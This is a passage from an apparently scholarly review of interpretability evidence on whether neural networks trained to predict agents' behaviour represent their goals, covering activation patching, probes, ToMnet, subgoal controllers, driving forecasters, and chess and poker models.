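In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with some activations replaced by those from the source run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the usual reason for preferring this to adding noise or setting activations to a constant, which is that each patched component takes a value it would have on a real input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but in practice people tend to use the second term when testing a specific hypothesis about what the activations stand for.

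Patching can test whether a feature encodes the goal or the direction of the walker on the line. In the base run, blue is on the right and the walker has stepped right twice, so the probability that it wants blue is 0.94 and the probability of another step right is 0.76. In the source run, the walker has made the same moves, but red is on the right, so it probably wants red. The network gives the same prediction in both runs. The researcher then copies the supposed goal feature from the source run into the base run. If the feature encodes the goal, the patched network should treat the walker as wanting red, which is on the left in the base run, and the probability of a step right should fall to 0.24. If it encodes direction, the prediction will stay at 0.76.

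When researchers patch activations from one run of a model into another and get an answer that neither run originally gave, the result is hard to explain as a copied answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) patched activations from a story whose answer was "tea" into one whose answer was "coffee", and the model answered "beer".

To score many such trials, researchers write down the algorithm that they think the network follows, such as "estimate the goal, find it in the layout, step towards it". They make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the two give the same output:

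$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network output}_i = \text{algorithm output}_i\right]$$

A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100% when activations are swapped between runs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. If each of its two hidden units stored one input, copying the first unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would change the answer to "true". The answer stays "false" because each unit holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the hidden activations by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and every swap then produces the predicted answer. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues train the rotation to maximise the share of swaps that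 produce the predicted answer, keeping the network's weights fixed.

This search has the same problem as an overly powerful probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with more flexible, non-linear maps and reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a represented goal unless the map is simple and scores much lower on an untrained network.

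The patched activations may also hold the information needed to compute a variable instead of the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues found a part of a language model that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but closer inspection showed that it consisted of two records, one of each word. Similarly, an apparent goal feature might be the walker's displacement stored next to a copy of the layout. Whether that counts as representing the goal depends partly on the definition, but the difference would matter to someone who wanted to read out the goal as a single variable.

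Even copied activations can put a model in an unnatural state if only some of them come from the source run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. But it can also activate normally dormant pathways that happen to produce the expected output, which would make a false hypothesis look confirmed.

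A successful patch shows that a feature is enough to change the prediction, but the network might also reach the same answer in other ways. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether the network needs the feature. A second copy of the information could survive elsewhere in the activations, and fitting a new probe after the deletion is one way to look for it.

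The tests so far have compared the model with an algorithm the researcher wrote. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares it with the predicted agent itself. The researchers edit the mental state their model has inferred, put a simulated agent into the same state, and check whether the agent goes on to pursue the goal the model now predicts. This is a demanding test of whether a representation tracks a real agent's goals, but it requires an agent whose mind the researcher can edit, so it can't be used with human players or authors.

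For any apparent goal feature, then, there are several rival explanations to exclude:

| What the feature might be instead | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent's position or direction | Move the possible goals and test the same probe again; patch between layouts where the same move serves different goals |
| Wording that tends to accompany a goal | Test on reworded stories; compare with a classifier that receives only the words |
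| The probe's own computation | Measure selectivity with a control task; run the same probe on an untrained network |
| A correlated trait, such as skill | Test on agents who share the trait but differ in their goals, and patch between them |

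## Models that predict movement in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers choose every agent's goal and can rearrange the layout. They can therefore compare what a predictor encodes with the true goals, and check whether it encodes only an agent's position or direction. The two most detailed studies come from DeepMind in 2018 and Google in December 2025.

### Inferring which object an agent wants

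Rabinowitz and colleagues called their predictor ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It has three networks, which are trained together. A character network turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a vector and adds the vectors together. A mental-state network processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction network combines both outputs with the current layout and predicts what the agent will do.

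Adding the vectors suits the problem because, by Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds on a goal, which is the same as adding to the logarithm of the odds. The character vector could therefore work as a running total of the evidence for each goal, much as net displacement does for the walker on a line.

The agents moved through mazes of 11 by 11 cells with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own reward for reaching each object, and the researchers drew these rewards so that nearly every agent had one strong favourite. Every move cost 0.01, walking into a wall cost 0.05, and reaching any object ended the episode. The agents planned by value iteration, which works out how much reward an agent can still collect from each cell $s$. It starts from a guess and repeats the update

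$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + V(s') \right]$$

until the values stop changing. Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward or cost of move $a$, and $s'$ is the cell it leads to. Since a detour of twenty moves cost only 0.2, an agent almost always went to its favourite object if it could reach it.

ToMnet was shown one move by an agent in each of up to ten mazes, then predicted the agent's behaviour in a new maze. The objects were in new places, so repeating the agent's earlier moves would not have worked. ToMnet's predictions improved with the number of past mazes. Even with no past mazes, they were better than chance, because ToMnet had learned what all the agents had in common, such as moving away from corners.

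When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character vector to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the agents separated by preferred object. ToMnet was also trained to predict which object the agent would end up reaching, which for these agents is nearly the same as predicting the goal. But they mention that the separation also appeared when ToMnet predicted only the next move, so the model came to encode goals from behaviour alone.

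ToMnet's design helped produce this result, though. Everything the network carried over from earlier mazes had to pass through those two numbers, and an agent's favourite object was almost the only useful thing to know about it. A network that predicted well would almost have to encode the favourite there. An ordinary transformer has no such narrow channel, so it could spread the same information over many positions and layers.

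In another version, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 reward per move. Even an object worth 1 did not justify more than two extra moves, so these agents generally went to the nearest object. After ToMnet observed an agent take a long route to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would go to the orange object from anywhere in the next maze. After it observed an agent take a short route to a green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would go to whatever object was close. An agent that goes to the nearest object may want that object or may only be avoiding further moves, and ToMnet's predictions reflected this ambiguity.

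ToMnet learned this from 32 million training examples, in two million batches of 16. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, relay the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet inferred goals about as well as a six-month-old, but an infant who learned the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a reason to doubt that such a network would learn to represent goals from a small set of recordings of real people, though it isn't evidence that ToMnet itself lacks such a representation.

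### Agents that are harder to read

Rabinowitz and colleagues then replaced the planners with neural networks trained by reward. These agents had to step on a marked subgoal before going to their favourite object. Some were blind and received only their own last move and reward. Others saw a window of five by five cells but had no memory, and a third group had both the window and a memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on another 120.

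They also shuffled the character vectors within a batch of agents, so that ToMnet predicted one agent's behaviour from another agent's vector. This is a crude form of activation patching. Lower losses in the table are better, and assigning equal probability to all five actions (four moves and staying put) gives a next-action loss of 1.61.

| Version of ToMnet, on new agents | Loss on next action | Loss on objects reached |
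|---|---|---|
| Without character or mental-state network | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Complete | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Complete, character vectors shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| Complete, mental-state outputs shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |

When given the wrong character vector, ToMnet did worse than guessing at the next action, so it was using the vector. Its predictions of which objects the agent would reach depended far more on the character vector than on the mental-state output, which fits the idea that the vector holds the agent's preference. But replacing the vector changed everything in it at once, including whether the agent could see, so this test can't isolate the effect of the preference.

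The vectors for these agents were hard to interpret. ToMnet trained poorly with two numbers per agent, and with eight the researchers could not make out any structure. They then added an information bottleneck, which charges the network for the information it passes on. The character network now produced a probability distribution $q$ over vectors, and the training loss became

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

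with a similar charge for the mental-state network. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ departs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution that contains nothing about the agent. The researchers raised $\beta$ gradually from 0 to 0.01.

ToMnet used four of the eight dimensions, two to distinguish the three kinds of agent and two to distinguish the preferred objects. For blind agents, which cannot show a preference in their behaviour, the preference dimensions stayed at their uninformative default. The vectors also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following walls on its left and the other by following walls on its right.

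The network may have represented the goal before the bottleneck was added. The researchers were trying to plot the vectors, and a linear probe might well have found the preference even when the plots looked like noise. But the clear separation of goals from other traits came from combining prediction with a penalty on information, so it isn't evidence that prediction alone would separate them as clearly.

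### Agents with false beliefs

The same mazes provided a false-belief task, which tests what an observer expects of someone who has missed a change in the world. An agent that wants the blue object sees it, walks away to step on the subgoal, and would normally go back to it. When the agent reaches the subgoal, the objects may swap places. ToMnet is given the whole maze, including the new positions, but the agent sees only what is inside its window.

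When the blue object moved within the agents' view, they became much less likely to turn back. When it moved outside it, their next move did not change. ToMnet predicted both patterns for agents outside its training data. However, it also predicted that changes some way outside the agents' view would have an effect, so it had not learned a sharp boundary. It also correctly predicted that the agents would adjust their course later.

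ToMnet could make much the same predictions by learning only that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move. A test on agents with different fields of view helps to rule this out. Some saw only three by three cells and others as many as nine by nine, so a swap at a given distance was visible to some and not to others. ToMnet had to infer from an agent's past behaviour how far it could see, and its predictions differed accordingly. They followed the same pattern even when the training mazes contained no swaps, so ToMnet can't have memorised how agents react to them.

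ToMnet could have made these predictions without a separate variable for what the agent believed. To get explicit beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to give the agents an extra output that reported where they took each object to be, and train ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It learned that agents with narrower windows more often report false beliefs. But a model trained only to predict behaviour never receives such reports, and the researchers doubt that the method would scale, because nobody has such access to other people's beliefs in real life. The extra output also had no influence on the agents' moves, so ToMnet learned to predict reports that may not have matched the beliefs the agents acted on.

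### Keeping track of the world

To predict an agent's movements, a model also has to track where the agent is. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* using BabyAI, a grid environment in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". They trained a transformer to predict the agent's next action from the instruction, the previous actions and the initial layout. Half of the training examples also included the layout just before the agent succeeded, but the model never received the layouts in between.

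A probe with one hidden layer located the agent correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% on an untrained network. The probe had the same opportunity to compute the location itself on the untrained network, so most of its accuracy must have come from the model's training. The model represented the objects less well. The probe scored lower on the types and colours of objects over the whole grid than a baseline that assumed nothing had moved since the start.

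This model receives the goal in its instruction, so the experiment can't show whether prediction leads a model to infer one. It does show that what a model encodes about the world depends on which goals it has to account for. Yun and colleagues trained another copy without instructions. The probe still located the agent 88.1% of the time, but its score for colours across the grid fell from 67.4 to 21.4, hardly better than the 19.7 for an untrained network.

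The model appears to have stopped representing colours because they no longer helped it predict the agent's moves. An agent in this task walks to one object and stops. Once a model without an instruction has worked out which object the agent is heading for, it can store the target as a place, because "the object in the top left corner" predicts the remaining moves as well as "the grey key" does. That estimate of the goal would not apply to another layout.

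### Subgoals in a next-move predictor

Kobayashi and colleagues gave their transformer no instruction and no special input for facts about the agent. Colours did have a lasting significance, because the eight colours formed four fixed pairs. The training data covered 16 tasks, each a sequence of three pairs. After finishing one pair, a walker goes on to one of two others, wherever they are on the grid.

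Kobayashi and colleagues penalised their networks for mispredicting each move, and could add a second penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for mispredicting the next observation. The second penalty may matter, because some networks trained with a very low $\lambda$ developed no subgoal representations that the researchers could control. The researchers suspect that this is specific to their grid, but it leaves some doubt about whether training a network only to predict actions reliably produces such representations.

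The researchers repeated much of the work with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. It has to reach coloured squares in sequence by applying forces to its eight joints, so each subgoal takes many small movements. The expert ants had learned from rewards and completed 80% of the training tasks. The model that predicted their behaviour was a recurrent network instead of a transformer.

The researchers looked for subgoals in the grid transformer by training a linear probe at each layer to predict which pair the walker was currently pursuing. Accuracy was around 30% in the early layers, against a chance level of about 25%, and jumped to about 50% in the middle layers. The probes gave the correct pair a higher probability as the walk went on, and decoding stayed good in the later layers. In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, decoding got worse near the output, much as belief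 states faded from the last layer in Shai and colleagues' experiments.

Because the colours were in different places on each walk, the probe can't have succeeded by reading direction alone. But it might have read a record of which colours the walker had already stepped on. Each colour belongs to one pair, so once a walker has stepped on the first colour of a pair, its current subgoal is certain. Before that, the colours already visited leave two possible subgoals, or four at the very start. If all 16 tasks were equally common and every stretch between colours took equally long, an observer who tracked only the visited colours would name the right pair about 71% of the time.

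The probe's 50% is well below this. Either the network retained only part of the evidence or it stored some of it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The rise over time is also ambiguous, because the longer a walker has been pursuing a pair of colours, the more likely it is to have already stepped on one of them. A cleaner test would score the probe only on the first stretch of each walk, when the walker's movements are the only evidence about its goal. The researchers could also have run the probe on an untrained network. The least trained network in their comparison had already trained for 16,000 steps.

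### Steering the predictor to new sequences

The interventions are stronger evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true subgoals as labels, and switched the matrices on in a chosen order while the network stayed frozen. The test task in the grid was a sequence of 12 colours, twice as long as any in training. None of its five transitions from one pair of colours to the next occurred in any of the 16 training tasks. The transitions in the ant's test task were also all new.

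With controllers in the middle of the network, both models completed these sequences at a high rate. In training, walkers had always gone from the first pair to the third or fourth, so the controllers had to override the network's learned predictions to send it to the second. This suggests that the network can pursue each subgoal separately and has not just memorised whole routes or tasks.

Controllers generalised better when the underlying network had trained on prediction for longer, and they still worked when the recorded walkers had sometimes made random moves. If the controllers' success had come mostly from the matrices, the amount of earlier training should have mattered much less.

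In the late layers, the subgoal was easy to decode but controllers worked less well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar gap between decoding and use in a simulated pushing task. Four models that predicted how the scene would develop had probe scores within 0.03 of each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a planner used these models to choose actions, its success rate ranged from 49% to 93%, depending on the model.

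The controllers do not show whether the network uses the same features when it infers a walker's subgoal from its moves. To test whether the network's own estimate of the subgoal drives its predictions, one could copy mid-depth activations from a run in which the walker is pursuing one pair into a run in which it is pursuing another.

### Finding subgoals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues next removed the subgoal labels. They attached a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the residual stream in the middle of the frozen predictor and produces the matrix to apply there. At each step it proposes a short code $\tilde{z}_t$ and a switching value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, and combines them as

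$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

The metacontroller keeps its previous code when $\beta_t$ is 0 and replaces it when $\beta_t$ is 1. The code determines the matrix. The metacontroller is trained to make the recorded actions more probable, with a penalty on the information in its codes, like the one on ToMnet's bottleneck.

The loss's penalty on information pushes the metacontroller to switch rarely, although the loss has no separate term for how often it switches. After training, $\beta_t$ stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the walker's subgoal changed. The jumps matched the subgoal changes almost perfectly for the ant as well, although its movements are continuous and have no obvious breaks.

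When the metacontroller and the predictor trained together, this structure disappeared. At most settings of the charge, the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning of the walk. In the ant experiment this happened even though the predictor started from its trained weights, so good initial representations were not enough if the predictor could keep changing. Plausibly, a predictor that is still training can learn to produce an entire walk from one code. A frozen predictor can respond to the metacontroller's changes only in ways it has already learned, and going to a particular pair seems to be one of them. If so, the comparison is good evidence that the subgoals were in the predictor and did not come from the metacontroller.

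The metacontroller had some advantages, however. During training, the part that proposes codes received the entire walk, including future moves, so it could identify a subgoal before the predictor had enough evidence. The metacontroller also worked better with cleaner demonstrations, and the researchers trained it on walks without random moves. It either keeps a code or replaces it, which fits a world where agents pursue one discrete subgoal at a time. People often pursue several aims at once and give them different weights, and the experiment provides no evidence about how a predictor would represent those aims.

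The individual codes had only moderate effects. The researchers collected codes that were active when an ant reached a certain colour, then switched them on mid-walk in new layouts. Ants then reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The researchers sampled these codes at random, so some probably never represented the intended colour.

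Google mainly wanted to make reinforcement learning more efficient. In the test tasks, a model receives its only reward after completing the whole sequence. The pretrained predictor would produce a successful sequence by chance about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. In what Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, a new network chooses the metacontroller's codes, and the frozen predictor turns each code into many steps of movement. The new network therefore has to explore only a handful of decisions per task.

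This method reached a high success rate in both worlds. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million attempts, including ordinary reinforcement learning, an earlier method for discovering subgoals called CompILE, and the metacontroller that had trained together with its predictor. A version that had to choose a new code at every step began with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. The codes are therefore practical units of behaviour, and training on prediction made them available. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, and the researchers say its success should be interpreted with care because the set-up was so controlled.

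### Predicting road users

Traffic forecasting models learn from recordings of real people, whose goals nobody has programmed. Some designers build goals into the model. *INTENT* (2025), for example, sorts road users into four classes of intention, including left, straight and right, and predicts a path for each. Such a model can't show whether it would have learned to represent intentions from prediction alone.

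In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) examined three forecasting transformers that had no such classes. Linear probes could read a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type (for example, pedestrian or vehicle) from the activations. Steering the activations along the corresponding directions changed the forecasts accordingly, and the predicted paths remained physically feasible. But all four properties describe how something moves, and a forecaster can largely infer them from the last few seconds of movement without estimating where the road user is going.

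Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, came closer to testing for goals by probing for vehicles' positions one to four seconds ahead. They studied a model that imitates recorded drivers, a forecaster called SMART, and a driving program trained by reward. In all three, probes predicted nearby vehicles' future positions better from the activations than from the raw input. This advantage shrank for the imitator as the positions were further ahead in time, but held steady or grew slightly for SMART. SMART's result is weak evidence that it represents drivers' intentions, because those intentions matter more to where a car will be in four seconds than in one.

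However, as the imitator trained on more data, its representations improved most for vehicles that went straight and much less for those that turned, and a driver's destination matters most at turns. Before collisions, the imitator's activations clearly distinguished the other vehicle only in the final second. The imitator also drove worse when the researchers removed all other traffic, which should have made driving easier, so it must have relied partly on accidental patterns in the recordings.

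Jeon and colleagues also altered what the models encoded about another vehicle's future position and checked whether the plan for the model's own car changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitator, 40 of 64 for SMART and 37 of 58 for the program trained by reward. They used another probe to read these plans from the later layers, so the experiment shows that information about one vehicle influences what the model encodes about another, but not that the car would have driven differently.

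None of these studies tested whether the models represent drivers' destinations, and the data would make that difficult. The scenes that Jeon and colleagues used last nine seconds, so most recordings end long before the driver arrives anywhere. Researchers therefore have no destination labels for training a probe, and distinguishing two drivers whose routes diverge only after the recording ends would do little to improve the model's predictions.

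## Models that predict human moves in chess and poker

Nearly everyone who plays chess or poker wants to win, which makes it hard to use game records to look for represented goals. A predictor can store the wish to win, like any shared goal, in its weights. Players differ in skill, style, hidden cards and what they are trying to do over the next few moves. Only the last is a goal in the ordinary sense, and it is the hardest to label because players rarely write down their plans.

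Online records do contain other traces of what players were thinking. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games from the chess website Lichess. Besides the next move, Allie predicts how long the player will think, whether they will resign and who will win. Players' games also show their individual style. *Matilda* (2026) describes models that can identify players from their games with high accuracy, and others that learn to predict a particular person's moves from only about 20 games. But a style can be a taste for attacking, which is something like a preference, or just a set of memorised openings.

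Human chess moves offer some indirect evidence of plans. How good a move is depends almost entirely on the current position, so if players chose moves purely on merit, knowing their earlier moves wouldn't make them easier to predict. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found that their model Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially better when it also received the previous seven positions. Maia-3 already receives both players' ratings, so the history must contain information about the players that their ratings don't. Monroe and colleagues suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play. A plan that lasts for a few moves would explain the improvement, but so would a habit of reacting to the opponent's last move.

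### Inferring a player's skill

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They read the position of the pieces from its activations and changed its predicted moves by editing the position encoded there. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe could also read the position when the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

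The moves in those games were random, so there were no players for the model to learn about. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used 16 million human chess games from Lichess instead. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character of a game's text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models never received a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings, but they learned to track the board. In the larger model, linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board and left the text unchanged, 92% of the moves it produced were legal on the altered board, up from about 41% without the edit.

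Lichess rates players based on their results, on a scale similar to the Elo system used in tournaments. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe trained on an untrained network. The gap was small partly because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range was usually close. He then trained a probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. Some of the evidence about skill is therefore easy to extract from the raw text, but training the network made the probe considerably more accurate.

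To test whether the model uses its estimate, Karvonen calculated a steering vector by contrasting 2,000 games by strong players with 2,000 by weak players. He added this "skill vector" to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting (roughly 1300 Elo). Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates in percent, counting a draw as half a win.

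| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, randomised | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, randomised | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because an arbitrary change to a network is much more likely to make it play worse than better.

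The vector helped much less on normal boards. Karvonen suggests this is probably because the average player in the training data was rated 1690, above the model's own ability. In an ordinary game, the model was already predicting people who played about as well as it could, so the vector could add little. After 20 random moves, however, the game looks like one between terrible players, and a good predictor would expect more terrible moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector apparently offset this inference and restored much of the model's ability.

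This is close to what the mixture formula predicts, with skill in place of the goal. But it isn't clear whether the vector represents only skill. Someone who plays badly on purpose produces much the same record as someone who can't play well, and people who lose on purpose are probably too rare for the model to have learned the difference.

A model can also outplay the people it learned from without representing what they were trying to do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300. When the researchers almost always chose the model's most probable move, it played at a level of about 1500. *Transcendence* explains this by comparing the choice of the most probable move to a majority vote, which is a simpler explanation than the model working out the players' aim and pursuing it more competently. If 30%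 of weak players find the best move in a position and the other 70% make a dozen different mistakes, the best move is still the most popular one. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less diversity in its data.

### Predicting a weaker player's mistakes

Karvonen's models had to infer skill, but *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a predictor of human moves that receives the players' ratings as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Researchers can therefore change only the rating while keeping the position and the weights fixed.

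Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used this to study what happens inside Maia-2 when it predicts a mistake. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the model's top prediction was a blunder at the lowest rating and changed to the best move at some higher rating. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. For each position, they checked which of 172 concepts applied. These were simple facts about the board, such as whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once.

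Linear probes identified these concepts with an average accuracy of about 96% at every rating. A probe trained on activations at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest. In the lowest rating band, below 1200, Maia-2's top prediction was the best move only 14.4% of the time. When it predicts that a beginner will leave their queen to be captured, its activations still contain information that the queen is in danger.

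The team then tested whether this information was enough to find the better move. They froze everything except the output layer, a single linear map from activations to moves, and retrained that layer to choose the best move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to amplify features associated with the relevant concept. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the top prediction was the best move.

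| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

An output layer trained only on activations at the highest rating did nearly as well in the lowest rating band, at 80.0%. So the activations for a weak player contain most of the information this layer uses, in much the same form as the activations for a strong player.

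Weak players overlook threats, so Maia-2 has to predict some blunders to predict their moves accurately. The same weights also have to predict the moves of strong players, who do respond to threats. Maia-2 seems to compute the threat in either case and use the player's rating to determine how much it affects the predicted move.

A predictor's representations may not reveal the agent's beliefs, because the model may represent that the queen is in danger when the predicted player has no idea. Similarly, ToMnet received the whole maze when it had to predict an agent that could see only part of it. Inferences about goals also depend on what the player has noticed, because a player who leaves their queen to be captured may have missed the threat or may be sacrificing the queen deliberately. Jiao and colleagues probed for facts about the board, but not for a separate representation of what the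 player had noticed. Maia-2 might have no such representation, and simply give threats less influence at low ratings.

The team chose positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating, so accuracy at that rating is zero by construction. The 14.4% figure is therefore little evidence of how Maia-2 predicts weak players in general.

The design of Maia-2 also makes it likely that simple facts about the board remain represented in the network at every rating. One part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect. The rating then influences how the attention layers combine the results, but it does not remove what is already in the residual stream.

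The 82.8% probably overstates how much of the solution was already in the activations. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each output layer on positions where its concept applied and the best move dealt with it. If the concept is "the opponent's piece on e5 is poorly defended", the best move in all of these positions is to capture on e5, so an output layer could do well by favouring that capture without using much else from the activations. On positions selected for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer had learned to use its own concept, but a fixed preference for certain moves would produce the same pattern. The experiment with amplified features had a smaller effect, but it is less open to this objection because it did not retrain the output layer.

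Jiao and colleagues point out that the rating enters Maia-2 in the attention layers, before the output layer, so the success of a new output layer doesn't show that the original one is where the model adapts to skill. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found signs of a wider change in the smallest version of Maia-3. He removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads with the most influence on a move were, on average, deeper in the network. The shift was 0.88 of a layer (out of eight) for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen together, and smaller for other moves. The influence on blunders also moved deeper, although the model assigned them lower probabilities at higher ratings.

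Finally, all 172 concepts describe the current position. A model could encode every threat on the board without representing the sequence of moves that a strong player would find, or the one that a weak player is planning.

### Hidden cards in poker

Each poker player has private cards, and their bets are evidence about those cards. An ideal predictor would maintain probabilities for each player's possible hands and estimate how that player tends to bet. Poker is therefore a good test of whether learning to predict bets leads a model to represent what an agent knows.

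For *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) could not find a large enough set of complete hand records, so they simulated more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. Their results are therefore about artificial agents, not human players. The agents bet according to their estimated chance of winning and randomly chosen traits, such as how often they bluff. The team trained a GPT-2-style transformer to fill in missing entries in the records of these hands, so it could use what happened before and after each gap.

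They then probed for the rank of a player's hand, meaning its category, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer about 98%. They also trained a non-linear probe to predict equity, the chance that a hand will win. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, which corresponds to explaining about a third of the variation.

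Kamel and colleagues tested the probes on hands that neither the model nor the probes had been trained on. They limited the number of examples of common hand ranks so that a probe could not do well by always choosing the most frequent one, and they repeated the hand-rank experiment with five random seeds. But they report no untrained-network baseline and no intervention. This is a serious gap because hand rank follows directly from cards that appear in the record. The best results came from the earliest layers, where the activations are still close to the input, and the non-linear probe did much better than the linear one. Both results would make sense if the probe was working out the hand rank itself.

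The equity probe is also a weak test of whether the model infers players' hands from their bets. Kamel and colleagues masked everyone's private cards except player one's, and predicted how strong player one's hand was. This is uncertain because the other hands are unknown, but a model can estimate it from the visible cards alone. A more informative test would hide a player's cards and try to read them from the activations after that player has raised. Since the simulation set each agent's tendency to bluff, researchers could also check whether the model treats a raise by a frequent bluffer as weaker evidence of a good hand.

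### Look-ahead in networks trained on search

The strongest evidence that a chess network represents future moves comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The engine plays against itself, choosing each move by searching, and the network learns to match how often the search explored each option (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

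This is formally prediction, since the network assigns probabilities to an agent's moves, but the agent is a search program built to win that examines many possible continuations before choosing a move. The network has to reproduce those choices in one pass, without searching. If it learns to look ahead, that may be because it is compressing a procedure that looks ahead thoroughly on every move, which people do only sometimes and often badly.

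Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network with the engine's search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. Each solution begins with a move by the player, the opponent's reply and a second move by the player. A simple probe on the network's activations predicted the destination square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

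Jenner and colleagues also patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In the middle of the network, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the odds on the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching other squares had much smaller effects. They also found an attention head that often carries information from this square back to the square of the first move. So at least on hard puzzles, the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one.

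Later studies extended the result. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) found largely separate, parallel computations for different candidate moves. In one position, Leela assigned a probability of 28.8% to a move that gave immediate checkmate and 35.8% to another move. Lin and colleagues traced this partly to features that gave too much weight to defence.

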